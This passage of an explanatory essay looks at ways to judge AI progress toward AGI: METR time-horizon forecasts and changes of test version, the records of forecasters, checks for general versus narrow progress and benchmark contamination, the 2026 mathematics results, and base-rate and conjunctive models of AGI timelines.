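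Suppose a forecaster estimates how long the horizon will take to rise from one hour to 160 hours, which is 7.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the forecast is 51 months. The same AI progress measured on the new version has a doubling time of $7/1.206\approx5.8$ months, which shortens the forecast to about 42 months. The forecast date is nearly nine months earlier, although no AI system has changed. The 95% confidence interval for $b$, 1.021 to 1.390, gives forecasts from 37 to 50 months.

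Seven systems are too few to be sure of the size of this effect. Costa estimates that a comparison of seven reliably detects only departures from 1 of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% departure would take around 31 systems. A later revision could therefore stretch the scale by 10%, and probably nobody would notice.

The choice of scale can matter even more. Costa also compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 when Costa used the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer and 1.98 with the logarithm of the percentage. The same twelve scores can therefore make MMLU-Pro look like a shifted version of MMLU or like an exam on which gains are twice as large.

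Costa's audit asks five questions of the evidence, which an assessor can turn into a procedure. Here it is applied to the forecast of month-long tasks by April 2027:

1. **Write down exactly what will have happened if the forecast is right.** "A 50% horizon of 160 hours on METR's software tasks" is a claim someone can check. "AI can do a month of an employee's work" is a much larger claim, and the trend does not support it.
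2. **Count the systems for which you have both the supposed cause and the result.** This forecast uses only dates, so it assumes that whatever has driven progress will continue. If somebody justifies it by planned spending on compute, ask how many systems connect compute to horizons.
3. **Find every change of test.** The working week comes from METR's new tasks and the earlier horizons from version 1.1. Either use one version throughout or convert between them with systems measured on both, and carry the uncertainty of the conversion into the date.
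4. **Record how each result was obtained.** This includes the harness, the computation allowed per task and the treatment of cheating. If one of these changed along the line, some of the slope may come from the change.
5. **Count independent sources instead of data points.** Then look for a measurement by somebody else. OpenAI's internal figures are one, and they suggest slower growth.

The forecast is reasonably well supported for software tasks. It could easily be wrong by six months, but the doubling time has held up in several reanalyses. The forecast is poorly supported for jobs, because the first and fifth steps are weak there.

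A horizon of months is also hard to interpret. Most work that takes a person months involves other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained. Cotra also points out that although several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, a year-long project is usually a collection of shorter jobs. A system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage a project of any size by splitting it up and giving the parts to copies of itself. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But it could work for many software projects, and then the horizon would understate what AI can do.

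### The record of forecasters

METR's data allow a small check of how well extrapolating the trend has worked. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February, tenfold annual growth predicts 46 hours by Astra's release in September, and threefold growth predicts 23. METR's result for Astra, about a working week, is much closer to the prediction from the faster rate. Some of that agreement is luck, because the 12-hour estimate was uncertain and the tasks had changed. The same essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

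People's forecasts have been less accurate than extrapolating the trend line. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours. She had started from the long-run trend and raised her estimate slightly in case the recent acceleration was real. By early March she thought 24 hours was far too low.

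Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, from October 2026, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly all of them were too low. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting world events) missed by the most, and AI experts did better. The superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most people, but he had predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and models reached 94% by September.

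Forecasters who keep erring in the same direction should correct for it. An assessor in late 2026 should therefore treat the recent rate of progress as the central case, instead of blending it with the slower rate of earlier years, and give early dates more weight than feels natural. Adding 20% to allow for acceleration, as Cotra's forecast did, is not enough.

The correction has limits, though. Most of the forecasters failed to foresee the same acceleration, so their errors are not independent. *METR Time Horizons* links that acceleration to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly while it used only a small part of their computing budgets. If that explanation is right, the errors could shrink or reverse once the easy expansion ends. Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, so adopting the most optimistic forecast would also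 have been a mistake, though a smaller one.

Todd's clearest examples of underestimated progress are a mathematics score and company revenue, and Cotra's is a set of software tasks. These examples justify expecting further surprises on tests with checkable answers. They are much weaker grounds for predicting an earlier date at which AI can do an ordinary job, because hardly anyone has made precise forecasts about that and scored them.

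In March, Cotra revised her guess to a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, on the kind of tasks METR then used. Starting from a horizon of one working week in September, even the fast trend reaches only about 85 hours by the end of December. Models newer than Astra may close the gap, but Cotra may also have overcorrected after being too cautious in her previous forecast.

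## Telling general progress from narrow progress

A forecast about software tasks is a forecast about AGI only if the ability behind those tasks is general. People have often been too quick to assume that it is.

### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel warned AI researchers about what he called the first-step fallacy, the belief that an early success must be the first step on a path to the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, said that people who commit it imagine a continuum with AI at the end, so they count even a trivial improvement to a program as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

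The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restates the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). People hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called Watson a first step into "cognitive systems", and others called GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence". Mitchell agrees with Dreyfus that the obstacle people keep overlooking is common sense.

A monkey that climbs a tree gets closer to the moon, but climbing trees will never take it there. Similarly, a real improvement in AI can come from a method that can't improve much further. This may not be true of every advance, but anyone who calls an advance progress toward AGI needs a reason to think the method can keep improving.

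Deep Blue was narrow progress, because hardly any of the chess knowledge and special hardware that IBM's engineers gave it was useful for anything else. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was just as narrow. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis from late 2025, uses AlphaGo as an example of a superhuman system that nobody could sensibly ask to do anything else.

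But DeepMind developed AlphaGo's methods into MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without being told the rules. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a reply to Mitchell that accepts that the fallacy is real, cites this as evidence that solving one game can lead to progress on a whole class of problems. Still, the method was much more general than any system DeepMind built with it, because MuZero had to be trained separately for each game. All the games also had a clear score.

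The reply also argues that GPT-3 was already somewhat general and does not belong with chess programs. In hindsight, this looks right. GPT-3 could attempt translation, programming and poetry with no change to the system, and its successors improved at all three. It was far more reasonable to call GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence than to call Deep Blue one. An assessor needs a way to tell such cases apart when they happen.

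### Five checks

1. **Try kinds of task that the developers did not prepare for.** A narrow system fails immediately. The weakness of this check is that outsiders rarely know what a developer prepared for. Epoch AI also suspects that tests on which the best models do badly get the most attention, which would make models look less general than they are.

2. **See whether scores on different tests rise and fall together.** If they do, one general ability may lie behind them. But scores will also rise together if developers work on everything at once.

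3. **Find out how much task-specific data each gain cost.** Ideally, a developer trains a model on one kind of task and measures the effect on others. If extra maths training adds 20 points in maths and 5 in law, a quarter of the gain carried over. If nothing carried over, the developer bought a skill, in Chollet's sense. Only developers can run this experiment on the leading models, and they seldom publish the details. Their spending is a weaker clue. Epoch AI reports heavy investment in specialised data, such as practice environments for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skills transferred well. But companies might buy this data even if they did.

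4. **Check that one system has all the abilities.** Ten specialist programs can top ten leaderboards without any general system existing. An assessor should take all the scores from the same model with the same settings. This check can't distinguish a system with one general ability from a system whose developers taught it many separate skills.

5. **Watch the weakest ability.** A general advance should eventually improve what a system is worst at, and developers have less incentive to train for an ability that nobody advertises. One candidate is learning from experience. In EBR-bench, models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence of them getting better with practice. This was before GPT-6 Astra. The weakness here is that the "weakest ability" depends on which abilities are on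 the list, the same problem that affects averages of ability scores.

### Finding a general factor

Only the second check has a large statistical literature. Most of it uses principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of test scores that account for most of the differences between systems.

Suppose six imaginary models take three tests:

| Model | Year | Maths | Coding | Law |
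|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| B | 2024 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| C | 2025 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| D | 2025 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| E | 2026 | 75 | 90 | 90 |
| F | 2026 | 85 | 70 | 70 |

The analyst puts all the tests on the same scale and plots each model as a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per test. Here the points lie close to a line that runs from low scores on every test to high scores on every test. If the tests had nothing in common, the points would form a round cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first in which they spread out most, and so on.

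The correlation between each pair of tests in the table is 0.889. When three tests all have the same positive correlation $r$ with one another, the first component weights them equally, and its share of the total variance is

$$\frac{1+2r}{3}=\frac{1+2(0.889)}{3}\approx 93\%$$

One number per model therefore captures nearly all the differences between these six. Factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, differs mainly in that it sets aside the variation unique to each test.

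Real scores show the same pattern, though less strongly. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied models not yet trained to follow instructions. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample from a public repository. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) add newer systems.

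| Study | Systems | Tests | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI, late 2025 | those with at least 8 scores | those created since 2023 | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model settings | 12 | 74.5% of shared variance |

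The shares are not strictly comparable, because the methods differ and a small set of similar tests tends to produce a high figure. Among people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac give several reasons why it might be higher for language models. Half of their tests had more than 500 questions each, so chance had little effect on those scores, and none of the tests involved spatial ability. Nine of the twelve tests also came from a single exam, MMLU.

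A general factor is useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues used the scores of models weaker than GPT-3.5 on simple tests to accurately predict how GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a series of actions. Zhu held out each of four benchmarks based on professional or multi-step work and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, only slightly less than the 81% explained by three separate factors.

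It also justifies a single index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates how hard each of many benchmarks is and how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, then gives each model the score that best fits its results. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index can compare models that never took the same tests, but Lewis points out that its equal intervals depend on modelling assumptions, as IQ's do.

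However, a general factor describes how systems differ and does not measure how capable they are. A group of very weak models can show a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac make the same point about people, who show a general factor at every level of ability. So the 90% in Krakauer's study does not measure how close the models were to AGI or any other goal.

### Newer models are better at everything

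In the imaginary table, every test has an average of 20 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 80 in 2026. Subtracting each year's average leaves only how good a model was *for its time*:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +10 | −5 |
| B | −10 | −10 | +5 |
| C | +10 | −5 | +10 |
| D | −10 | +5 | −10 |
| E | −5 | +10 | +10 |
| F | +5 | −10 | −10 |

All three correlations are now exactly zero, and the first component's share falls from 93% to 33%, the lowest possible for three tests. Knowing that a model is good at maths for its year no longer helps predict whether it is good at law. The whole factor came from newer models doing better on all three tests, which would happen if their makers had simply trained for those tests.

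Real studies usually fit a trend line to each benchmark and analyse what is left over. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data it fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Both results suggest that some models are better across benchmarks than others released at the same time.

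Removing the trend is an imperfect test because it also removes real progress. If one general ability had risen steadily each year and the remaining differences were noise, the imaginary table could look exactly the same. So if a factor disappears when the trend is removed, that isn't good evidence against a general ability. A factor that remains is evidence of something general, but it isn't conclusive, since a rich company can outspend its rivals on every kind of training in the same year.

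Analysts would also like to remove the effect of training compute, but most of the closed systems in Costa's audit had no compute estimate. Among 58 models with known compute, Zhu found that removing the effects of date and compute together lowered the factor's share by 9 points, compared with 16.5 points for removing date alone.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been breaking up since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. On four tests, its share of the variance fell from 92% among eight models to 64% among four later ones. But random scores for four models on four unrelated tests would typically produce a first component with about 60% of the variance, so the later figure shows very little. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

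### One ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they do so because customers want all of them.

Its evidence for the contingent world comes from the second principal component. Models that score high on this component are good at multi-step computer tasks but weak at vision and advanced maths. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had focused on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at maths. The component was only borderline significant, but Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software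 engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports the same pattern in most generations of Claude, although the gap in maths may be narrowing.

The best evidence for the deep world comes from scaling. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models built to the same recipe, the general component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. These models had not yet received instruction training, and their developers had not taught the larger ones extra subjects. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also found that the first component rose with compute while the next two stayed almost flat.

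There is good evidence that training bigger models on more text improved many abilities together. It is much less clear that the reinforcement learning behind recent gains does the same. Even in the contingent world, AI could keep improving in all areas, but only as long as developers could pay for each improvement.

### Contamination and lookalike tasks

A model can score well on a test because it memorised questions that were in its training data, a problem called contamination. The most direct way to find it is to search the training data for the test questions, but usually only the developer can do that, and a search for matching phrases misses translations and paraphrases. An outsider can change the names and numbers in the questions without making them harder, then test the model again. If the score drops a lot, the model had probably memorised the originals.

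A safer method is to keep some questions private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in its top tier, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the private ones. It therefore solved 25% of the private problems and 11% of those OpenAI could access, whereas contamination would have made the second figure higher.

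Testers can also write questions about events after the model's training. OpenAI similarly built a new version of a cybersecurity test from recent software flaws because exposure to older ones might have affected the scores.

Training on lookalike tasks is harder to detect than training on the test questions themselves. A developer can generate thousands of problems in the style of a test without copying any of them. The model really does get better at problems in that style, so private questions in the same style won't expose the training. A sign of it is that the model does much better on a famous test than on an obscure test of the same skill. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of this kind of training.

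### The mathematics results of 2026

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's top tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Astra solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

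AI also settled open questions in mathematics. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, and in July Levent Alpöge presented Claude Fable 5's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. OpenAI published results on ten more problems in August, and the Navier–Stokes solution followed in September.

**Contamination** cannot explain most of this. Astra scored 97.6%, so it must have solved nearly all of the private problems, and nobody can leak the solution to an open problem. However, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's point that contamination is a matter of degree. A model may copy a forgotten proof, or it may combine known techniques in a new way, as human mathematicians do all the time.

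Tao also objects that the announcements leave out how many problems the AI failed to solve, how much the attempts cost, and how much people helped. Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test that avoids these omissions. They chose 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five models $300 per question to find a computer-checked answer without help. Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Solving two open problems for $300 each is extraordinary by the standards of 2025, but a list of successes alone would be misleading because it would omit the 66 questions Astra didn't solve.

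The problems were new, but developers have trained models intensively on mathematics because a program can check the answers. Solving these problems therefore does not show how a model would handle a kind of task it had not been trained on.

**One system.** Astra passes this check easily, unlike AlphaGo, which could only play Go. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model that saturated Tier 4 also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task.

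GPT-6 Astra gained only somewhat more in maths than elsewhere. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it a general ECI of 166, up from 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index using benchmarks from one field, and gives Astra 170 in maths and 164 in software. Astra's maths score is 4 points above its general score, while its general score is 16 points above GPT-5's. On a separate index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol and tied with Claude Fable 5.1.

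OpenAI has not said how much mathematical training Astra received, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain carried over from other training.

There is little sign of comparable progress in the weakest ability. METR's staff judged that none of the AI evaluations that models designed in November were useful. Astra scored half as well as Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index.

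These results show general progress, but it is narrower than the headlines about mathematics suggest. A general-purpose system improved at many things at once, and the indices do not show mathematics improving far faster than everything else. But most of the benchmarks behind the indices also have answers that a program can check, so they can't show whether the gains extend to work that requires judgement. There is less evidence on such work, and it is less favourable. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence of general progress on checkable problems and weak evidence of progress on the rest. Large gains on tasks with no answer key, by a model not specially trained for them, would justify a stronger conclusion.

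### Could real progress be invisible?

All these checks assume that a system on the way to AGI will get better at something measurable, which Goertzel disputes. His *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a "core AGI hypothesis" that general intelligence is different in kind from narrow AI. Most researchers in his AGI community hold this hypothesis in some form, while many newer enthusiasts expect to reach AGI by improving current neural networks step by step.

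Goertzel has also argued that the parts of a general mind depend heavily on one another. Memory, for instance, is of little use without the ability to decide what to look up, and planning is of little use without knowledge. A system with most of its parts in place might therefore do much worse on any test than a narrow program built for that test. Funding whoever scores highest would then favour the narrow program.

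Low scores can conceal progress. Results on ARC-AGI-1 hardly moved for four years, then jumped when models learned to reason at length. But language models were visibly improving at many other tasks during those years, whereas under Goertzel's argument a project could be making progress while showing almost none on any test.

As it stands, the claim can excuse any failure, because a low score might always mean that one more part is missing. To make it testable, a project would have to list the parts in advance and say which ones should help each other. It could then build a small version and switch parts on and off. If $f$ is the system's score with a given set of parts, the benefit of combining parts $A$ and $B$ is

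$$f(A,B)-f(A)-f(B)+f(\text{neither})$$

Suppose the system scores 5 with neither part, 8 with $A$, 7 with $B$ and 40 with both. Adding the separate gains to the starting score gives 10, so combining the parts adds another 30 points. That would be evidence for Goertzel's view, even if a narrow program scored 60 on the same test.

The researchers would also have to say how many parts the project needs before its scores should start to rise. If all of those parts are running together and the scores are still near the starting level, missing parts can no longer explain the low scores.

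## How to judge whether a research program has a reasonable chance

General progress is evidence for the method that produced it, but it doesn't show that the method can reach AGI. The monkey in Stuart Dreyfus's analogy does get higher by climbing a tree, but it can't reach the moon that way.

An assessor first has to state the claim precisely. The claim is about a research program rather than a company or a single system, since a large lab may run several programs and hundreds of labs may share one. It also needs a definition of AGI, a date and an assumption about resources. "This approach will lead to AGI" can never turn out false, because its supporters can always ask for more time. A much more useful claim is that, if spending keeps growing at its present rate, the approach has at least a 10% chance of producing, by 2036, a system that can do any desk job as well as a typical professional.

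Researchers' confidence in their own programs is poor evidence, as Pennachin and Goertzel's hopes for Novamente showed. The criteria therefore have to be things an outsider can check:

1. Could somebody write the method down and run it today?
2. Can its supporters list the obstacles?
3. Have they measured how much extra effort buys?
4. Did they make predictions in advance, and did those come true?
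5. Are there enough money, hardware and people to take the method as far as it needs to go?

### Missing details or missing ideas

The first and most important criterion comes from a distinction drawn by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In 2016 he introduced the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI that can replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Its developers would still have to work out many details, such as which network design to use and how to keep training stable. But someone could already write the code and say that it might work, given enough computing power and tuning.

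Christiano contrasted this with alignment, which had several appealing proposals that nobody knew how to turn into code. Researchers needed good ideas before they could choose which experiments to run.

One can apply this distinction by asking what the researchers would do tomorrow with a hundred times the money. Researchers who can describe the machine they would build and the training run they would start are probably missing details, while those who would hire clever people and hope for a breakthrough are missing an idea. The United States had working rockets when it decided in 1961 to go to the Moon, and money could buy bigger ones. Supporters of the National Cancer Act of 1971 hoped to repeat that success, but biologists did not yet know which genes make a cell cancerous, and a larger budget could not ensure that they would find out by a given date.

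Passing this test is not enough, so the other criteria are needed too. Anyone can write a program that tries every possible program until one behaves intelligently, but it would run for longer than the age of the universe. Researchers can also believe they are missing only details, then work those out and find that they are still missing an idea.

### Obstacles, returns and resources

A useful list of obstacles includes a test for each one that would show when the researchers had overcome it. For example, "The system makes as many mistakes after a month in a job as on its first day" is more helpful than "The system lacks common sense", because researchers can count the mistakes. A list that keeps getting longer as the work proceeds is a bad sign.

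An assessor can use the measured returns on computing power to judge whether a program can afford to finish. Suppose a system fails at 40% of an important set of tasks, and its failure rate halves with each tenfold increase in computing power. Reaching 2.5% takes four halvings, or 10,000 times the computing power. If the developers can afford only 1,000 times as much, they will stop at 5%. They would then need a cheaper method, and the assessor would have to ask whether that requires a new idea.

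The improvements a research program produces also have to be in something relevant to AGI. Stockfish's developers know very precisely how much each change improves the engine, but those changes only make it better at chess.

A lack of money counts heavily against a program that needs an enormous training run next year, but much less against a young program, because funding can grow quickly once there are results.

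### Reading a program's record

Around 1970 the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge research programs by how they change over time. He said a program has a core idea that its researchers refuse to give up, and supporting assumptions that they adjust when the program fails at something. All programs have failures, so one failure is little reason to reject a program. A program is *progressive* if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is *degenerating* if the adjustments only explain failures after they happen.

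Newton's physics was progressive. Edmond Halley used it to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did.

Hubert Dreyfus applied Lakatos's idea to symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence by writing knowledge down as explicit symbols and rules. He had been assessing such work since the 1960s, when the research organisation RAND recruited him to evaluate its AI program (Brey, 2001). In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), he called symbolic AI a degenerating program. Its early systems did well in tiny artificial worlds, such as a table with a few coloured blocks on it. Researchers expected to extend them to everyday life, and Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. It wasn't, because everyday life takes a huge amount of common sense that nobody had managed to write down.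 Researchers usually responded by adding more facts and rules. A shortage of facts could explain the failure, but that explanation predicted nothing new unless somebody said how many facts would be enough.

An assessor can collect the predictions that any program's researchers made before they had the results, including the ones that failed. The assessor can then look at how the researchers explained each failure and whether anyone could test the explanation. "It needed more training data" is testable, since somebody can supply more data. "It needs one more component" is testable only if the researchers name the component in advance, and the same is true of Goertzel's missing parts.

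Whether a research program has a reasonable chance depends on how broadly one defines the program. Strom and Darden (1996) titled their review of Dreyfus's book *Is Artificial Intelligence a Degenerating Program?*, and the best answer is that symbolic AI was degenerating but AI as a whole wasn't. In an essay from the 1980s, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two rival programs that emerged in the early 1950s. One treated the computer as a system for manipulating symbols, and the other as a medium for modelling the brain. Researchers had largely abandoned the brain-modelling program by the early 1970s. It recovered when they got better training methods, more data and faster computers, and today's language models descend from it.

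Someone who applied Lakatos's test to neural networks in 1975 would probably have called them a degenerating program. That judgment would have fit their record, but neural networks later recovered, and Lakatos accepted that such recoveries happen. A bad record is therefore a reason to lower the estimated probability that a program will succeed, but not to zero.

### A base rate for the whole field

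All of these judgements are subjective, so it helps to have a starting figure that does not depend on them. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI began as a field. Each year this person hears only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson asks what chance this person should give to AGI in the next few years.

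In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The person needs an initial guess at that chance, which we can write as $1/(v+1)$. It's as if they had already seen one success and $v$ failures before the field began. After $m$ real years of failure, their estimate for the next year falls to $1/(v+m+1)$. The chance of failing in every one of the next $n$ years is then

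$$\frac{v+m}{v+m+1}\times\frac{v+m+1}{v+m+2}\times\dots\times\frac{v+m+n-1}{v+m+n}=\frac{v+m}{v+m+n}$$

because everything else cancels. The chance of at least one success is

$$P=\frac{n}{v+m+n}$$

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, $v$ is 299. After 70 years of failure, from 1956 to 2026, the chance of AGI in the next 10 years is $10/(299+70+10)$, or 2.6%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the chance is $10/179$, or 5.6%.

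If we start with a 1 in 300 chance of success per year, 70 years of failure lower the estimate for the next year only to 1 in 370. Someone who expected the work to take centuries should not be very surprised that 70 years have not been enough. Failure since the 1950s is therefore a weak argument against AGI arriving soon, though it is a good argument against the view that AGI would be easy.

The first-year chance matters much more. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement:

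- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the fact that failures are missing from such a list, Davidson's conservative estimate is 1 in 300, which gives a field a 25% chance of succeeding in its first century.
- **Technologies that transform work and society.** There have been perhaps two, which suggests a chance below 1 in 130.
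- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians historically solved about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year. These are the best data, but Davidson considers them the least relevant.

Davidson settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and admitted that all the arguments for it were fairly weak. The estimate for AGI also depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research effort or in computing power, a decade of rapid growth contains more trials. In 2021, defining trials by research effort raised the central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, and defining them by computing power raised it to about 15%.

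One reader of Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI, let alone to give it a probability. The objection is fair if we take the trials literally, since nobody could have built AGI in 1956. But the 1-in-300 figure is another way of expressing the 25% chance of AGI in the first century, which people can sensibly argue about.

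### Adding the evidence of progress

By design, the method ignores everything AI systems can do. It would have given almost the same answer in 2026 if AI had advanced no further than chess programs. It also gives a figure for the whole field, which has to be divided among all the competing programs.

Evidence of progress should therefore change this probability. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence would be if AGI were less than ten years away than if it were not. A probability of 2.6% is odds of 10 to 369. If the evidence described in earlier sections, such as software tasks a week long and new games learned in fewer moves than people need, is ten times as likely when AGI is near, the odds become 100 to 369, a probability of 21%.

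| First-year chance | Next 10 years, after 70 years of failure | If the evidence is 10 times as likely when AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 37% |

The factor of ten is only an illustration, and the hard part is choosing the right factor. It should be large for results that would be very surprising if AGI were still far away, and below one for evidence that AGI is not close, such as a weakness that persists however much developers spend on fixing it. If scores on ten benchmarks all rose because of one new training method, they count as roughly one piece of evidence, so multiplying ten separate factors would exaggerate their effect.

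Davidson also notes that the base rate isn't very useful when people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving. For example, people can predict the number of transistors on a chip without it. The base rate is somewhat useful for AI, because researchers can measure progress on many tasks but don't agree on how much of the distance to AGI those tasks represent.

### Multiplying the obstacles

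Another way to estimate a program's chances is to list everything that has to go right, give each item a probability and multiply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, did this for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied ten probabilities:

| Requirement | Chance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
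| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The method requires people to state their worries and shows which one matters most, in this case running costs. But two errors can distort the total, usually in opposite directions.

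**Leaving obstacles off the list makes the calculated chance of success too high.** If a program must also clear three unlisted obstacles and has a 70% chance at each, its true chance is about a third of the calculated one. People are especially likely to leave out ideas the program still needs, because it's hard to name an idea that nobody has had.

**Treating related obstacles as independent usually makes the total too low.** Suppose there are five obstacles, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of clearing all five is $0.5^5$, or 3%. But suppose they all depend on whether the core idea is sound. If it is, each obstacle has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. With even odds that the idea is sound, each obstacle still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of clearing all five is

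$$0.5\times0.9^5+0.5\times0.1^5\approx 30\%$$

This is nearly ten times as high, although the chance for each obstacle is the same.

Davidson gives a more extreme example, in which AGI initially required 1,000 independent breakthroughs and researchers have made 997 of them. The last three have resisted 64 years of effort. Even if each had a 50% chance of being made in the first year of effort, the chance of getting all three in the next 16 years is 0.8%. In this calculation, the 997 successes have no effect on the odds of the last three. That is absurd, because a field that has solved 997 problems is probably good at solving problems.

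The remedy is to estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to do this. Their 46% estimate for chips and power assumes a world already on the way to AGI, and they would have given a much lower figure otherwise. This is a good answer to the objection that they treated the steps as independent.

It does not fully answer a commenter who called their case needlessly conjunctive, meaning that it required too many things to go right at once. The commenter compared it to saying that the sum of five random quantities has a $1/2^5$ chance of being above average because each quantity has to be above average. The real chance is about a half, since a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. The commenter later conceded that the paper's estimate of running costs does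 allow for algorithms far more efficient than the brain, but still could not see what the earlier steps were meant to add.

An assessor should therefore use the list to find the most serious obstacle and treat the total with suspicion. Comparing the total with the base rate also helps. For the same 20 years, 2023 to 2043, Davidson's formula with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives about 5%. Some of the gap is justified because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also require cheap robots. The rest has to be justified by specific evidence that the obstacles are unusually hard.

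### When the clock starts

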